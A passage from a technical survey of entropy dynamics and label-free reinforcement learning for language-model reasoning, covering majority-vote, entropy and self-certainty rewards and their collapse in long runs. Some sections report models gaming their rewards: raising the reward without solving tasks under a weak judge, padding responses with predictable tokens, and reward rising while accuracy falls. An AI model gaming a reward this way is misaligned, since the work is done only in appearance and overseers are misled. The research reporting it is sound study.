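The correct label raises entropy here because the right answer is in the minority. On problems the model usually gets right, the correct label and the majority vote reward the same answer, and both lower entropy. Cui and colleagues' measurements fit this. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no clipping, and treated each whole response as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve resembled that of the entropy decrease. It was smaller on hard prompts, where the model's preferred responses are less reliably correct.

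Covariance is also unevenly distributed over tokens. Cui and colleagues found that at the first training step it averaged 0.003 over all tokens, but 5.65 over the top 0.02 per cent. Their methods for preserving entropy, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, therefore restrict only the updates with high covariance.

### Likely and unlikely tokens

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort updates into four cases, according to the sampled token's probability and the sign of its advantage:

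| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy therefore rises when training rewards an unlikely token or penalises a likely one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out where the boundary between likely and unlikely lies. If only the logit of token $k$ changes, by $\varepsilon$, the covariance formula reduces to

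$$\Delta H \approx -\,\varepsilon\,\pi(k)\,\big(\log\pi(k) + H\big)$$

The sign switches at $\pi(k) = e^{-H}$, so the same probability can count as likely in one context and unlikely in another. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.3. If a single alternative has the other 0.7, the boundary is at 0.54, and rewarding the token raises entropy. If 70 alternatives have 0.01 each, the boundary is at 0.028, and rewarding the token lowers entropy.

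A real policy-gradient update also changes the logits of tokens the model did not sample, which shifts the boundary somewhat. In the example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, rewarding the likely token lowers entropy by 0.089 per unit of step size and advantage, and rewarding the unlikely one raises it by 0.355. The second effect is four times as large, but the model samples the likely token four times as often, so the effects cancel on average if both tokens have the same advantage. Wang and colleagues prove that the same cancellation holds for a vocabulary of any size when the model trains on its own fresh samples. To first order, then, entropy consistently rises or falls only if advantages depend on probabilities. If the likely token has an advantage of +0.5 and the unlikely one has −2, entropy falls, and four fifths of the fall comes from penalising the unlikely token.

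Hao and colleagues tested the four cases one at a time, changing the GRPO updates for 10 per cent of the tokens in each. They doubled the weight of updates that should raise entropy or removed updates that should lower it, and all four interventions left entropy higher than in ordinary GRPO. They also found that training only on correct rollouts made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on wrong ones kept it high. Wrong rollouts consist mostly of tokens that were likely in their contexts, and penalising those tokens raises entropy. The result is therefore consistent with the two-token example, in which a penalty caused most of the fall in entropy.

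In ordinary training, the updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added up the estimated effects of all tokens on entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, as entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. The curve looked almost the same with only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, so the collapse doesn't require clipping.

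### How well the formula fits

Other measurements agree less well with the formula than Cui and colleagues' curves do. Hao and colleagues compared Cui and colleagues' estimate with the actual entropy changes of individual tokens and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 across three models. Their own estimate, which accounts for clipping and the entropy of each context, reached 0.61 to 0.72. One likely reason for the difference is that Cui and colleagues' token-level estimate compares a token's log-probability with the average over the whole batch, whereas the formula requires the average over alternatives in the same context. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy, and suggests this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while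 practical training uses a different optimiser.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the version of the formula that starts from changes in the logits. With failed training excluded, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5 per cent of cases. The relation between logits and entropy therefore seems sound, and the weaker step is probably the one from advantages to logits.

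Yu and colleagues point out that entropy can fall because a model drops its mistakes, settles on one wording of a solution, or abandons a different method that also works. The covariance could be the same in all these cases, so even an accurate prediction of the change in entropy doesn't show whether that change is useful.

### The sharpening theorem

In a large group, the majority answer is the model's most likely one. Its probability is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy over answers, because $H$ is an average of $-\log p$ and can't be less than the smallest value in the average. Therefore, to first order, rewarding that answer and penalising the others by an equal amount never raises answer entropy.

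He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved where repeated updates of this kind lead. Let $p_k$ be the total probability, after $k$ updates, of all responses that give the majority answer. In their analysis, each update aims to maximise the expected majority-vote reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. The optimum has the exponential form derived earlier. It multiplies the probability of every response with reward 1 by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

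$$p^*_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

Each ideal update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is about 2.72. Suppose the majority answer starts at 0.40 and another answer at 0.30:

| Ideal updates | Majority answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
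| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The formula doesn't include correctness, so the numbers are the same if the majority answer is wrong. If the other answer is correct, three updates cut the chance of finding it at least once in eight samples from 94 to 25 per cent.

The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the majority answer stays the same in every sampled group. The other is that each real update makes progress. As stated in the theorem, this means only that $p_k$ keeps increasing, which would not be enough: the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475 and so on, with each increase half the previous one, never passes 0.50. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Then $p_k$ converges to 1, and the policy converges to

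$$\pi_\infty(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y \mid x)/p_0 & \text{if } y \text{ gives the initial majority answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. All the probability goes to the initial majority answer, so semantic entropy falls to zero. Trajectory entropy need not, because ideal updates multiply all responses with that answer by the same factor and so preserve their relative probabilities.

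The theorem gives a convergence rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$, but the proof establishes this only for ideal updates. At $\beta = 1$, each ideal update eventually removes about 63 per cent of the remaining distance to 1, while an update that covers a tenth of the way to the optimum removes only about 6 per cent.

The KL divergence in this analysis is measured from the current policy at every step, so it limits the size of each step but doesn't tie the model to its starting point. With a KL penalty against a frozen copy of the initial model, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64 however long training ran. This protection depends on a large $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum would be above 0.999 even with a frozen copy.

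He and colleagues checked the theorem on four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, training on one problem at a time. The majority answer's share rose from between 6.6 and 15.1 per cent at the first step to between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent at step 50, and the majority answer never changed. But they sampled 1,024 responses per step to make the vote reliable, compared with eight in their usual training. An answer with a probability of 6.6 per cent is missing from a group of eight 58 per cent of the time, so the assumption of a stable majority is far less safe in the usual training.

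A theorem in *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids that assumption by using the expected reward, which averages each answer's majority-vote reward over all the groups the policy could produce, even groups of only two. If one answer is strictly more likely than the others at the start, the policy again converges to it. However, this result covers only average behaviour, and its proof explicitly leaves out the randomness of a run with sampled groups.

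### From majority votes to entropy rewards

He et al. extend the argument by writing most confidence-based rewards as a cross-entropy between the model's distribution and an anchor distribution. For the trajectory reward, the anchor puts all its probability on the sampled token, so the reward is the average log-probability of the response, $\log\pi(y \mid x)/|y|$. For the token-entropy reward, the anchor is the model's own next-token distribution, so the cross-entropy is the ordinary entropy. For majority voting with many rollouts, both distributions are over final answers.

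They then argue that these rewards share a feedback loop. Suppose response $y$ is more probable than $y'$ and earns a reward higher by $\Delta r$. An ideal update multiplies the ratio of $y$'s probability to that of $y'$ by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With this higher ratio, $y$'s reward advantage persists or grows, so the next update raises the ratio again.

The loop is easy to calculate for the trajectory reward. Take two responses of ten tokens each, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and let $\beta = 0.1$. An ideal update raises each probability to the power $1 + 1/(\beta|y|) = 2$ and rescales, so the first response's probability rises to 0.69 after one update, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. Each update squares the odds, whereas a majority vote multiplies them by a constant. The trajectory reward therefore has little effect when the two responses are almost equally likely and a strong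 effect once one is clearly more likely. Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels differ in much the same way for classifiers.

He and colleagues call the extension a proof sketch. It assumes that more probable responses earn higher rewards, which can be false for entropy rewards when they are averaged over length. A response of ten tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.35 and an average log-probability of −0.105. A response of 100 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.006, but its average log-probability is −0.051, so it earns the higher reward. The reward can thus favour long stretches of predictable text, and in their training runs entropy rewards often led to padding with repeated tokens.

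The token-entropy reward departs further from the premise. If responses were one token long, they would earn the same reward whichever token the model sampled, and GRPO would make no update. Longer responses earn different rewards only because they pass through different contexts. The reward still favours text in which the model is confident, but the majority-voting theorem doesn't establish that the most likely initial answer wins under it. He et al. also leave self-certainty, which rewards token distributions far from uniform, to a separate analysis.

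### Sampled groups, clipping and shared parameters

With small groups, the vote often goes to an answer other than the model's most likely one. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60 per cent of the time. The other answer wins about 27 per cent of votes among nine rollouts and 2 per cent among 99. If the less likely answer is right, larger groups make the reward worse, because the vote picks that answer less often. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally separates error due to random variation in the vote from error due to a wrong majority, and shows that more rollouts reduce the first but cannot correct the second.

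On average, the votes still push the model towards whichever answer is ahead. *Co-RL* (2026) derives this for two answers and an odd group size, with $p$ as the probability of the correct answer. On average, $p$ rises when it is above one half and falls when it is below, so one half is an unstable balance point. Near that point, a few chance votes could decide which answer a run ends up favouring. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models majority-vote training as a random race between the leading answers.

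The sharpening theorem also doesn't account for clipping. Xu and colleagues found that tokens clipped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those clipped at the lower limit would mostly have lowered it. Clipping can therefore change entropy by itself, which matters most when the rewards carry no information.

The largest simplification in the derivations is that every context has its own logits, so an update in one context has no effect in any other. In a language model, all contexts share the same parameters, so an update on one problem changes the responses to others. The update also changes which contexts the model reaches, which also affects average token entropy.

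*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that sharing parameters across problems makes wrong votes less harmful, because errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions. If they pushed in a similar direction, sharing could make them more harmful. For the first 15 steps, training accuracy under majority voting was indistinguishable from training accuracy under correct labels. The paper does not explain why the errors stay unrelated, and its main results stop at step 20, too early to rule out a later collapse.

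The theorem doesn't cover unseen problems either. It predicts that a model trained on a problem with a wrong majority answer will become more certain of that answer, but He et al. found that such training could still improve accuracy on problems outside the training set.

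## Training without labels: low entropy as the only reward

In theory, rewarding a model for its own confidence makes it more certain of what it already prefers, which may or may not make it more accurate. In the spring of 2025, several research groups tested this by replacing the correctness reward with a measure of the model's certainty. They used open language models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family. Mathematics scores rose, in some cases about as much as with correct labels. The methods differ in whether they measure certainty over final answers or over tokens, and in whether they use it as a reward or differentiate it directly.

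### Certainty about the final answer

Majority voting is the simplest case. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. The model writes 64 responses to each question to determine the majority answer, and GRPO then trains on 32 of them. Zuo and colleagues did this separately for four benchmarks: AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems), AMC (easier competition problems), MATH-500, and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

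| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before (%) | After (%) | Llama-3.1-8B before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

The trained models were also more accurate than a majority vote among the original model's responses. This is surprising because reinforcing each problem's initial majority answer would raise accuracy only to the level of the original vote. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC, the accuracy of the vote rose along with that of single responses. Shared parameters can explain this, since training on one problem can change the vote on another. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model learned more than a list of its most common answers.

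A vote ignores how the remaining responses are distributed, a loss of information that *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses formally. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, kept more of it. Their method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), aims to lower semantic entropy. It sorts the $G$ responses in a group by answer and rewards each response with the share of the group that agrees with it:

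$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G}$$

where $c(i)$ is the set of responses with the same answer as response $i$. On the primes problem, the four rollouts that answer 7 earn 0.5, the two that answer 6 earn 0.25, and the other two earn 0.125. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. A majority vote would give −1.00 to every rollout outside the majority, so EMPO penalises the correct minority answer less, though it still penalises it.

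The average reward in a group is $\sum_c p(c)^2$, whereas a reward of $\log p(c)$ would average exactly to negative semantic entropy. Both averages are highest when all the responses agree, so they favour the same end state. EMPO also skips questions whose semantic entropy is above an upper threshold, because even the most common answer is then unreliable. It skips those below a lower threshold because further training on them mainly adds overconfidence.

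Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested on separate benchmarks. EMPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7 to 48.1 per cent, compared with 46.8 for GRPO with correct labels. EMPO's lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where it solved three more of the 40 problems. The NeurIPS version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* gives a rise from 33.7 to 51.6 per cent. The untrained model's score differs between the versions, so the evaluation must have changed too.

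The method also works for free-form answers if a second model can judge whether two answers mean the same. A 300-million-parameter judge did this badly, and the model being trained often learned to raise the reward without solving the task. With a better judge, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.1 to 50.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Training on correct labels did better here, reaching 54.5 per cent, and the untrained model reached 46.8 per cent with only five worked examples in its prompt.

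Zhang and colleagues interpret EMPO as selecting reasoning that the model could already produce. In their mathematics tests, both EMPO and labelled GRPO raised pass@k when $k$ was small, but with tens or hundreds of samples the original model caught up and sometimes overtook them, a pattern that sharpening would produce.

### Certainty about each token

Voting requires answers that software or a second model can compare. Two programs that solve the same task may have almost no lines in common, so Agarwal and colleagues measured the model's certainty over tokens instead. Let $h(y)$ be the summed token entropy of a response $y$. EM-RL-sequence uses $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the reward, EM-RL-token uses $-h(y)$, and EM-FT uses $h(y)$ directly as a loss on the model's own responses.

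EM-RL-token and EM-FT use the same quantity but change the model differently. The expected value of $h(y)$ depends on the parameters in two ways, and the product rule separates them:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, h(y)\big]$$

The first term describes a change in which responses the model writes, and the second describes a change in how spread out its predictions are within a given response. EM-RL-token updates the model in the direction opposite to the first term, and EM-FT in the direction opposite to the second.

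Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B with equal probability. After A, the model chooses between two continuations with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy of the second choice is 0.33 after A and 0.67 after B, so EM-RL-token makes A more likely. On average it doesn't change the probabilities of the second choice, because both continuations of A earn the same reward, as do both continuations of B. EM-FT keeps A and B equally likely, because the gradient of entropy is zero when they are, and makes the likelier continuation more likely in both branches. If A starts a sound method and B a poor one, only EM-RL-token makes the model favour A.

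EM-RL-sequence combines the two effects by rewarding log-probability. The expected value of $h(y)$ is the trajectory entropy, so this reward follows the full gradient of that entropy. With fresh samples and equal step sizes, the average update is the sum of the other two methods' average updates.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 NuminaMath problems and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared their methods with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm that measures each rollout's reward against the average of the others. They also tested EMPO's reward, which is based on answer frequency.

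| Training | Correct labels in training? | Average maths score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 24.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 25.7 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 |
| Answer frequency | No | 40.7 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6 |
| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9 |

EM-RL-token's lead of 0.8 points over GRPO comes mainly from Minerva, a set of 272 university science problems, where EM-RL-token scored 30.9 and GRPO 25.0. GRPO was ahead on MATH-500 and AIME, and RLOO, also trained with correct labels, had the best average. The lead therefore isn't good evidence that confidence is a better reward than correctness. More importantly, every unlabelled method achieved most of the gain that training with labels did. EM-FT did so with one response per question instead of four and about a thirteenth of the computation.

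The code experiments started from a different model, whose average score rose from 22.3 to 27.0 per cent with EM-RL-token, compared with 25.4 for GRPO and 27.5 for RLOO. EM-FT reached only 22.8.

Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy without training. Their method, EM-INF, takes the logits for the next token, runs 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent on their entropy, and samples from the result. The descent stops at a minimum entropy, typically between 0.1 and 0.5. The most likely token remains the most likely, so the method would have no effect on a model that always picks that token. EM-INF raised the average maths score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.5 to 42.0 per cent. Lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates the distribution without reordering any tokens, raised it to 43.3 per cent. Sampling less randomly can therefore provide some of the benefit of low entropy without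 changing the model's parameters.

### Average entropy, and training on one problem

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, averaged token entropy instead of summing it. Their method, RENT, gives each response the reward $-H_{\text{tok}}(y)$ and trains with GRPO on five responses per question. Averaging removes the sum's tendency to favour short responses, but it rewards padding with predictable text.

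With RENT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2 to 82.3 per cent on MATH-500, from 42.3 to 51.8 on AMC and from 11.0 to 27.0 on AIME 2024, although rewarding correct formatting alone produced part of these gains. Prabhudesai and colleagues also ran majority voting on the same model. RENT averaged higher over five benchmarks, 57.7 against 55.9 per cent, but only because of AIME, which has 30 problems. Over the other four, the two methods differ by about a tenth of a point on average.

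Before training, they also measured which tokens' entropy best predicts whether a response is correct. Entropy near the end of the response was much more informative than entropy near the beginning, but the entropy of the final-answer tokens alone was a poor predictor. This may be because a model that has just written out a derivation usually copies its result with high confidence, whether or not the derivation is right.

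In the most extreme experiment, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on responses to a single question about wind pressure on a sail. The loss was the average token entropy, whereas EM-FT uses the sum. The model's average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and code rose from 29.2 to 51.1 per cent. In the paper's comparison, a model trained with correct labels on 1,200 problems scored 47.2, and minimising entropy on many unlabelled problems instead of one gave only 43.0.

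One problem cannot teach a model much mathematics, so the gain must come from changing how it uses what it already knows. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion and describe the method as a way to shape the model's output distribution rather than to learn. Its effect also depends on the model's previous training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already tuned to follow instructions, dropped from 50.3 to 49.8, and a model already trained by reinforcement learning with correct rewards dropped from 49.3 to 44.5.

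The results are also very noisy. Across 16 random seeds with identical settings, average scores on the mathematics benchmarks differed by up to a factor of two. Gao and colleagues report peak scores, and they chose a training sampling temperature that made the results more variable and the best runs better. Their 51.1 therefore shows what the method can achieve, and a typical run would probably score lower.

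A later version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, presented at ICML 2026, addresses the concern that Qwen models may have seen the test problems in pretraining. It pretrains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data strictly filtered to remove them, and still reports substantial gains after about ten steps of entropy minimisation on one problem. Memorised test answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

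### Self-certainty and the two distances from uniform

Minimising the entropy of a next-token distribution $p$ is the same as maximising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$, its divergence from the uniform distribution $U$. Reversing the order of the arguments gives a different measure of confidence. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log p_j$$

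The average of this second divergence over the tokens of a response is called self-certainty. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used it as the only reward in a method called Intuitor.

The two can disagree about which distribution is more confident. With a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Next-token probabilities | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$ |
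|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| Two tokens just under 0.5, two at one in a million | 0.69 | 5.87 |

The first distribution has lower entropy because one token is clearly the most likely. The second has higher self-certainty because, although it is split between two tokens, it gives almost no probability to the others. Entropy weights each token by its probability, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally. With a vocabulary of 150,000, self-certainty therefore mostly reflects how little probability the model gives to tokens it would hardly ever choose.

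Prabhudesai and colleagues call Intuitor "mode-seeking" and RENT "mode-covering", the reverse of what the terms usually mean. They normally describe fitting a distribution $q$ to a target $p$ with several peaks. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ makes $q$ cover all the peaks, while minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ lets it settle on one. If the target is the uniform distribution, Intuitor's self-certainty has the mode-covering form and RENT's entropy has the mode-seeking form. Neither term fits well, because both methods maximise a divergence and a uniform distribution has no peaks.

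Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with seven responses per problem. They tested it on mathematics and on two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O:

| Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | CRUXEval-O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
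| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on self-certainty worked somewhat less well than training on correct labels for mathematics, but better for code, even though none of the training problems involved code. Zhao and colleagues observed that the model began to write out its reasoning before its code, and they suggest that this reasoning helps. The gain on LiveCodeBench depended on the KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Without the penalty, the score was 8.1, below the base model's. The gain on CRUXEval-O remained without the penalty.

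The choice between a reward and a direct loss also mattered for self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues optimised it directly, accuracy rose and then collapsed, but training was stable when they used it as a GRPO reward.

They also combined self-certainty with correct labels. Averaging the two sets of advantages gave 63.2 per cent on MATH-500, slightly below labels alone. One pass through the data with self-certainty followed by one with labels gave 67.2 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for two passes with labels. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect of order. Reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation improved their model, but entropy minimisation after reinforcement learning made it steadily worse. Both results suggest that training on confidence is more useful before learning from labels than after it.

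### Models and tasks on which confidence helps little

Agarwal and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RLOO with correct labels raised the model's average from 19.6 to 25.6 per cent, while EM-RL-token reached 19.9 and the other two entropy methods about 20.5. The model could therefore improve on this data, but rewarding its confidence helped little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning habits that Qwen models have before training, which makes its confidence less reliable. Gao and colleagues' one-problem method also did little for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its average from 32.0 to 33.1 per cent, with a gain on AMC and a loss on MATH-500.

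Other experiments with Llama models went better, so the weak results are not a general property of these models. Zuo and colleagues improved Llama-3.1-8B by training it on the test questions, but Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on separate problems and raised its average from 20.8 to 26.3 per cent, close to the 27.0 per cent they obtained with labels. Using self-certainty as the reward raised the same model's MATH score from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent.

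EMPO failed to converge on Llama models without instruction training, and Intuitor couldn't lift one from near-zero accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think Qwen2.5 does better because its pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs written by an earlier instruction-trained model. Its answers are therefore fairly consistent from the start, which is necessary for a reward based on agreement to work.

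The clearest failure outside mathematics was in predicting people's values. Agarwal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 52 statements describing one person's views, taken from an international survey, and asked which of several further statements fitted that person. Training on about 70,000 such questions raised accuracy only from 65.9 per cent to between 66.0 and 66.3. The model's most confident guess may reflect what people of a certain kind tend to believe, and becoming more certain of it does not help predict the views of an individual who differs. Agarwal and colleagues report no run with correct labels on this task, so it is unclear how much a better reward would have achieved.

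### Where labels and test problems still enter

None of these methods uses a correct answer in its reward or loss. Several use correct answers elsewhere, or train on the problems that later serve as the test:

| Method | Training problems | Same problems in the test? | Other use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Each benchmark's questions | Yes | – |
| EMPO | 20,000 from NuminaMath | No | For free-form answers, a judge that others had trained with supervision |
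| EM-FT, EM-RL | 35,000 from NuminaMath (maths) | No | Accuracy on a validation set decides when to stop |
| RENT | Each benchmark's questions | Yes, except for GSM8K | – |
| One-shot | One from NuminaMath | No | Correctness of sampled answers decides which problem to use |
| Intuitor | 7,500 from MATH | No | – |

Training on test questions is legitimate if the goal is to do well on those particular questions, as it was for Tent's images, but the resulting gains are weaker evidence that the model has become better at mathematics. RENT's most informative results on that point are from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with separate training and test sets. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 38.1 to 49.2 per cent, but the other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Some started above 90 per cent and had little room to improve, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose only from 74.5 to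 74.8.

To choose their training problem, Gao and colleagues sampled the model's answers to many problems, checked them against the stored answers, and looked for problems the model solved only some of the time. Selection therefore needs a labelled collection, even though training needs only one unlabelled question. The stored answer to the sail problem is also slightly wrong, giving the wind speed as 12.8 when it should be the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.7. The entropy loss doesn't use the stored answer, so the error could affect only the selection.

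Early stopping is the most consequential use of labels. Agarwal and colleagues used accuracy on validation problems to decide when to stop each run, which was after 40 steps for EM-FT and 100 for the reinforcement learning methods. They did the same for GRPO and RLOO, so the comparison is fair, but someone without labels could not choose a stopping point this way. Entropy cannot replace the validation set, because it keeps falling after accuracy has started to decline. In Gao and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked at around step ten while the loss continued to improve.

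## Long runs: how training on confidence collapses

Many of the gains from training without labels came from short runs, or from runs that researchers stopped when accuracy on labelled problems was highest. In most experiments that continued training, accuracy peaked and then fell, sometimes below its starting level, while the reward kept rising. The timing depends on the model, the reward and the training problems, and some runs ended without collapsing.

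### The reward rises while accuracy falls

He et al. used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model with no instruction training, on the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems in DAPO-17k. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem, so one pass through the data took about 260 steps. Accuracy on AIME and AMC problems at first rose at least as fast as it did with correct labels, but then declined while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

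They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the correct label. On the primes problem, the vote rewards the four rollouts that answer 7, whereas the label would reward the two that answer 6. Only the two rollouts that answer 5 and 8 get the same reward from both, which is 0, so reward accuracy is 25 per cent. If training leads all eight rollouts to answer 7, the average vote reward rises from 0.5 to 1 and reward accuracy falls to zero. Reward accuracy also fell across DAPO-17k as the vote reward rose.

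A larger model with specialised mathematical training also collapsed. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority voting on three sets of problems and tested it on others. With MATH and with past AIME problems, the model's best accuracy roughly matched that of training with correct labels. With DAPO-17k, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 per cent of the final accuracy with labels, and then dropped substantially. As it dropped, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

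*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the EMPO paper, tested self-certainty, token entropy and trajectory entropy as rewards, each averaged over response length. Three Qwen models were trained on the 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then declined and eventually fell below its starting level. In some runs, the gradients became extremely large and the responses suddenly became much shorter.

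| Study | Models | Reward | Problems × rollouts per step | Accuracy starts to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Majority vote | 64 × 8 | Within 260 steps |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | 16 × 32 | After 400–600 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty and two entropy rewards | 128 × 8 | After about 20 steps |

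Step counts exaggerate the differences, because some studies use more problems per step than others. Twenty steps in *No Free Lunch* cover 2,560 problems, while 400 to 600 steps in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment cover 6,400 to 9,600. *No Free Lunch* reports that Qwen2.5-Math models improved throughout training. They might have collapsed in a longer run, as Shafayat and colleagues' model from the same series did, although the two studies used different rewards.

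### What improves first and what gets worse

Zhang and colleagues separated the correctness of Qwen2.5-3B's answers from their format. The numbers below are counts of right answers on MATH-500:

| Training step | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A scorer that accepts only the required format would show a gain of 28 problems by step 20, but the model was giving two fewer right answers than at the start. By step 40, it had lost another 28 right answers. The paper gives the final number of right answers as 235, but its own breakdown has 235 wrong answers, so it seems to have swapped the two totals. If so, the model lost 30 right answers over the whole run, not the 56 that the paper states.

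Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which tend to appear where the model is uncertain about the next token. Rewarding confidence makes these words rarer. At first this cuts rambling, so the model reaches a properly formatted answer before it hits the length limit. Later, the model stops reconsidering its first idea even when it is wrong. The frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps, which is consistent with this explanation. In Qwen3-4B's responses it fell from 0.053 to 0.044 by step 20 and then hardly changed, so the explanation fits any later decline in that model less well.

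### Tuning mostly changes the timing

He et al. varied four settings for each of five rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, averaged token entropy, averaged trajectory entropy and the probability of the whole response. Under majority voting, the number of problems per gradient update mattered most. Training was most stable with a single update on all 64 problems in a batch. With a separate update for each problem, it collapsed within 20 steps. By the later updates in a batch, the policy had moved away from the one that produced the votes.

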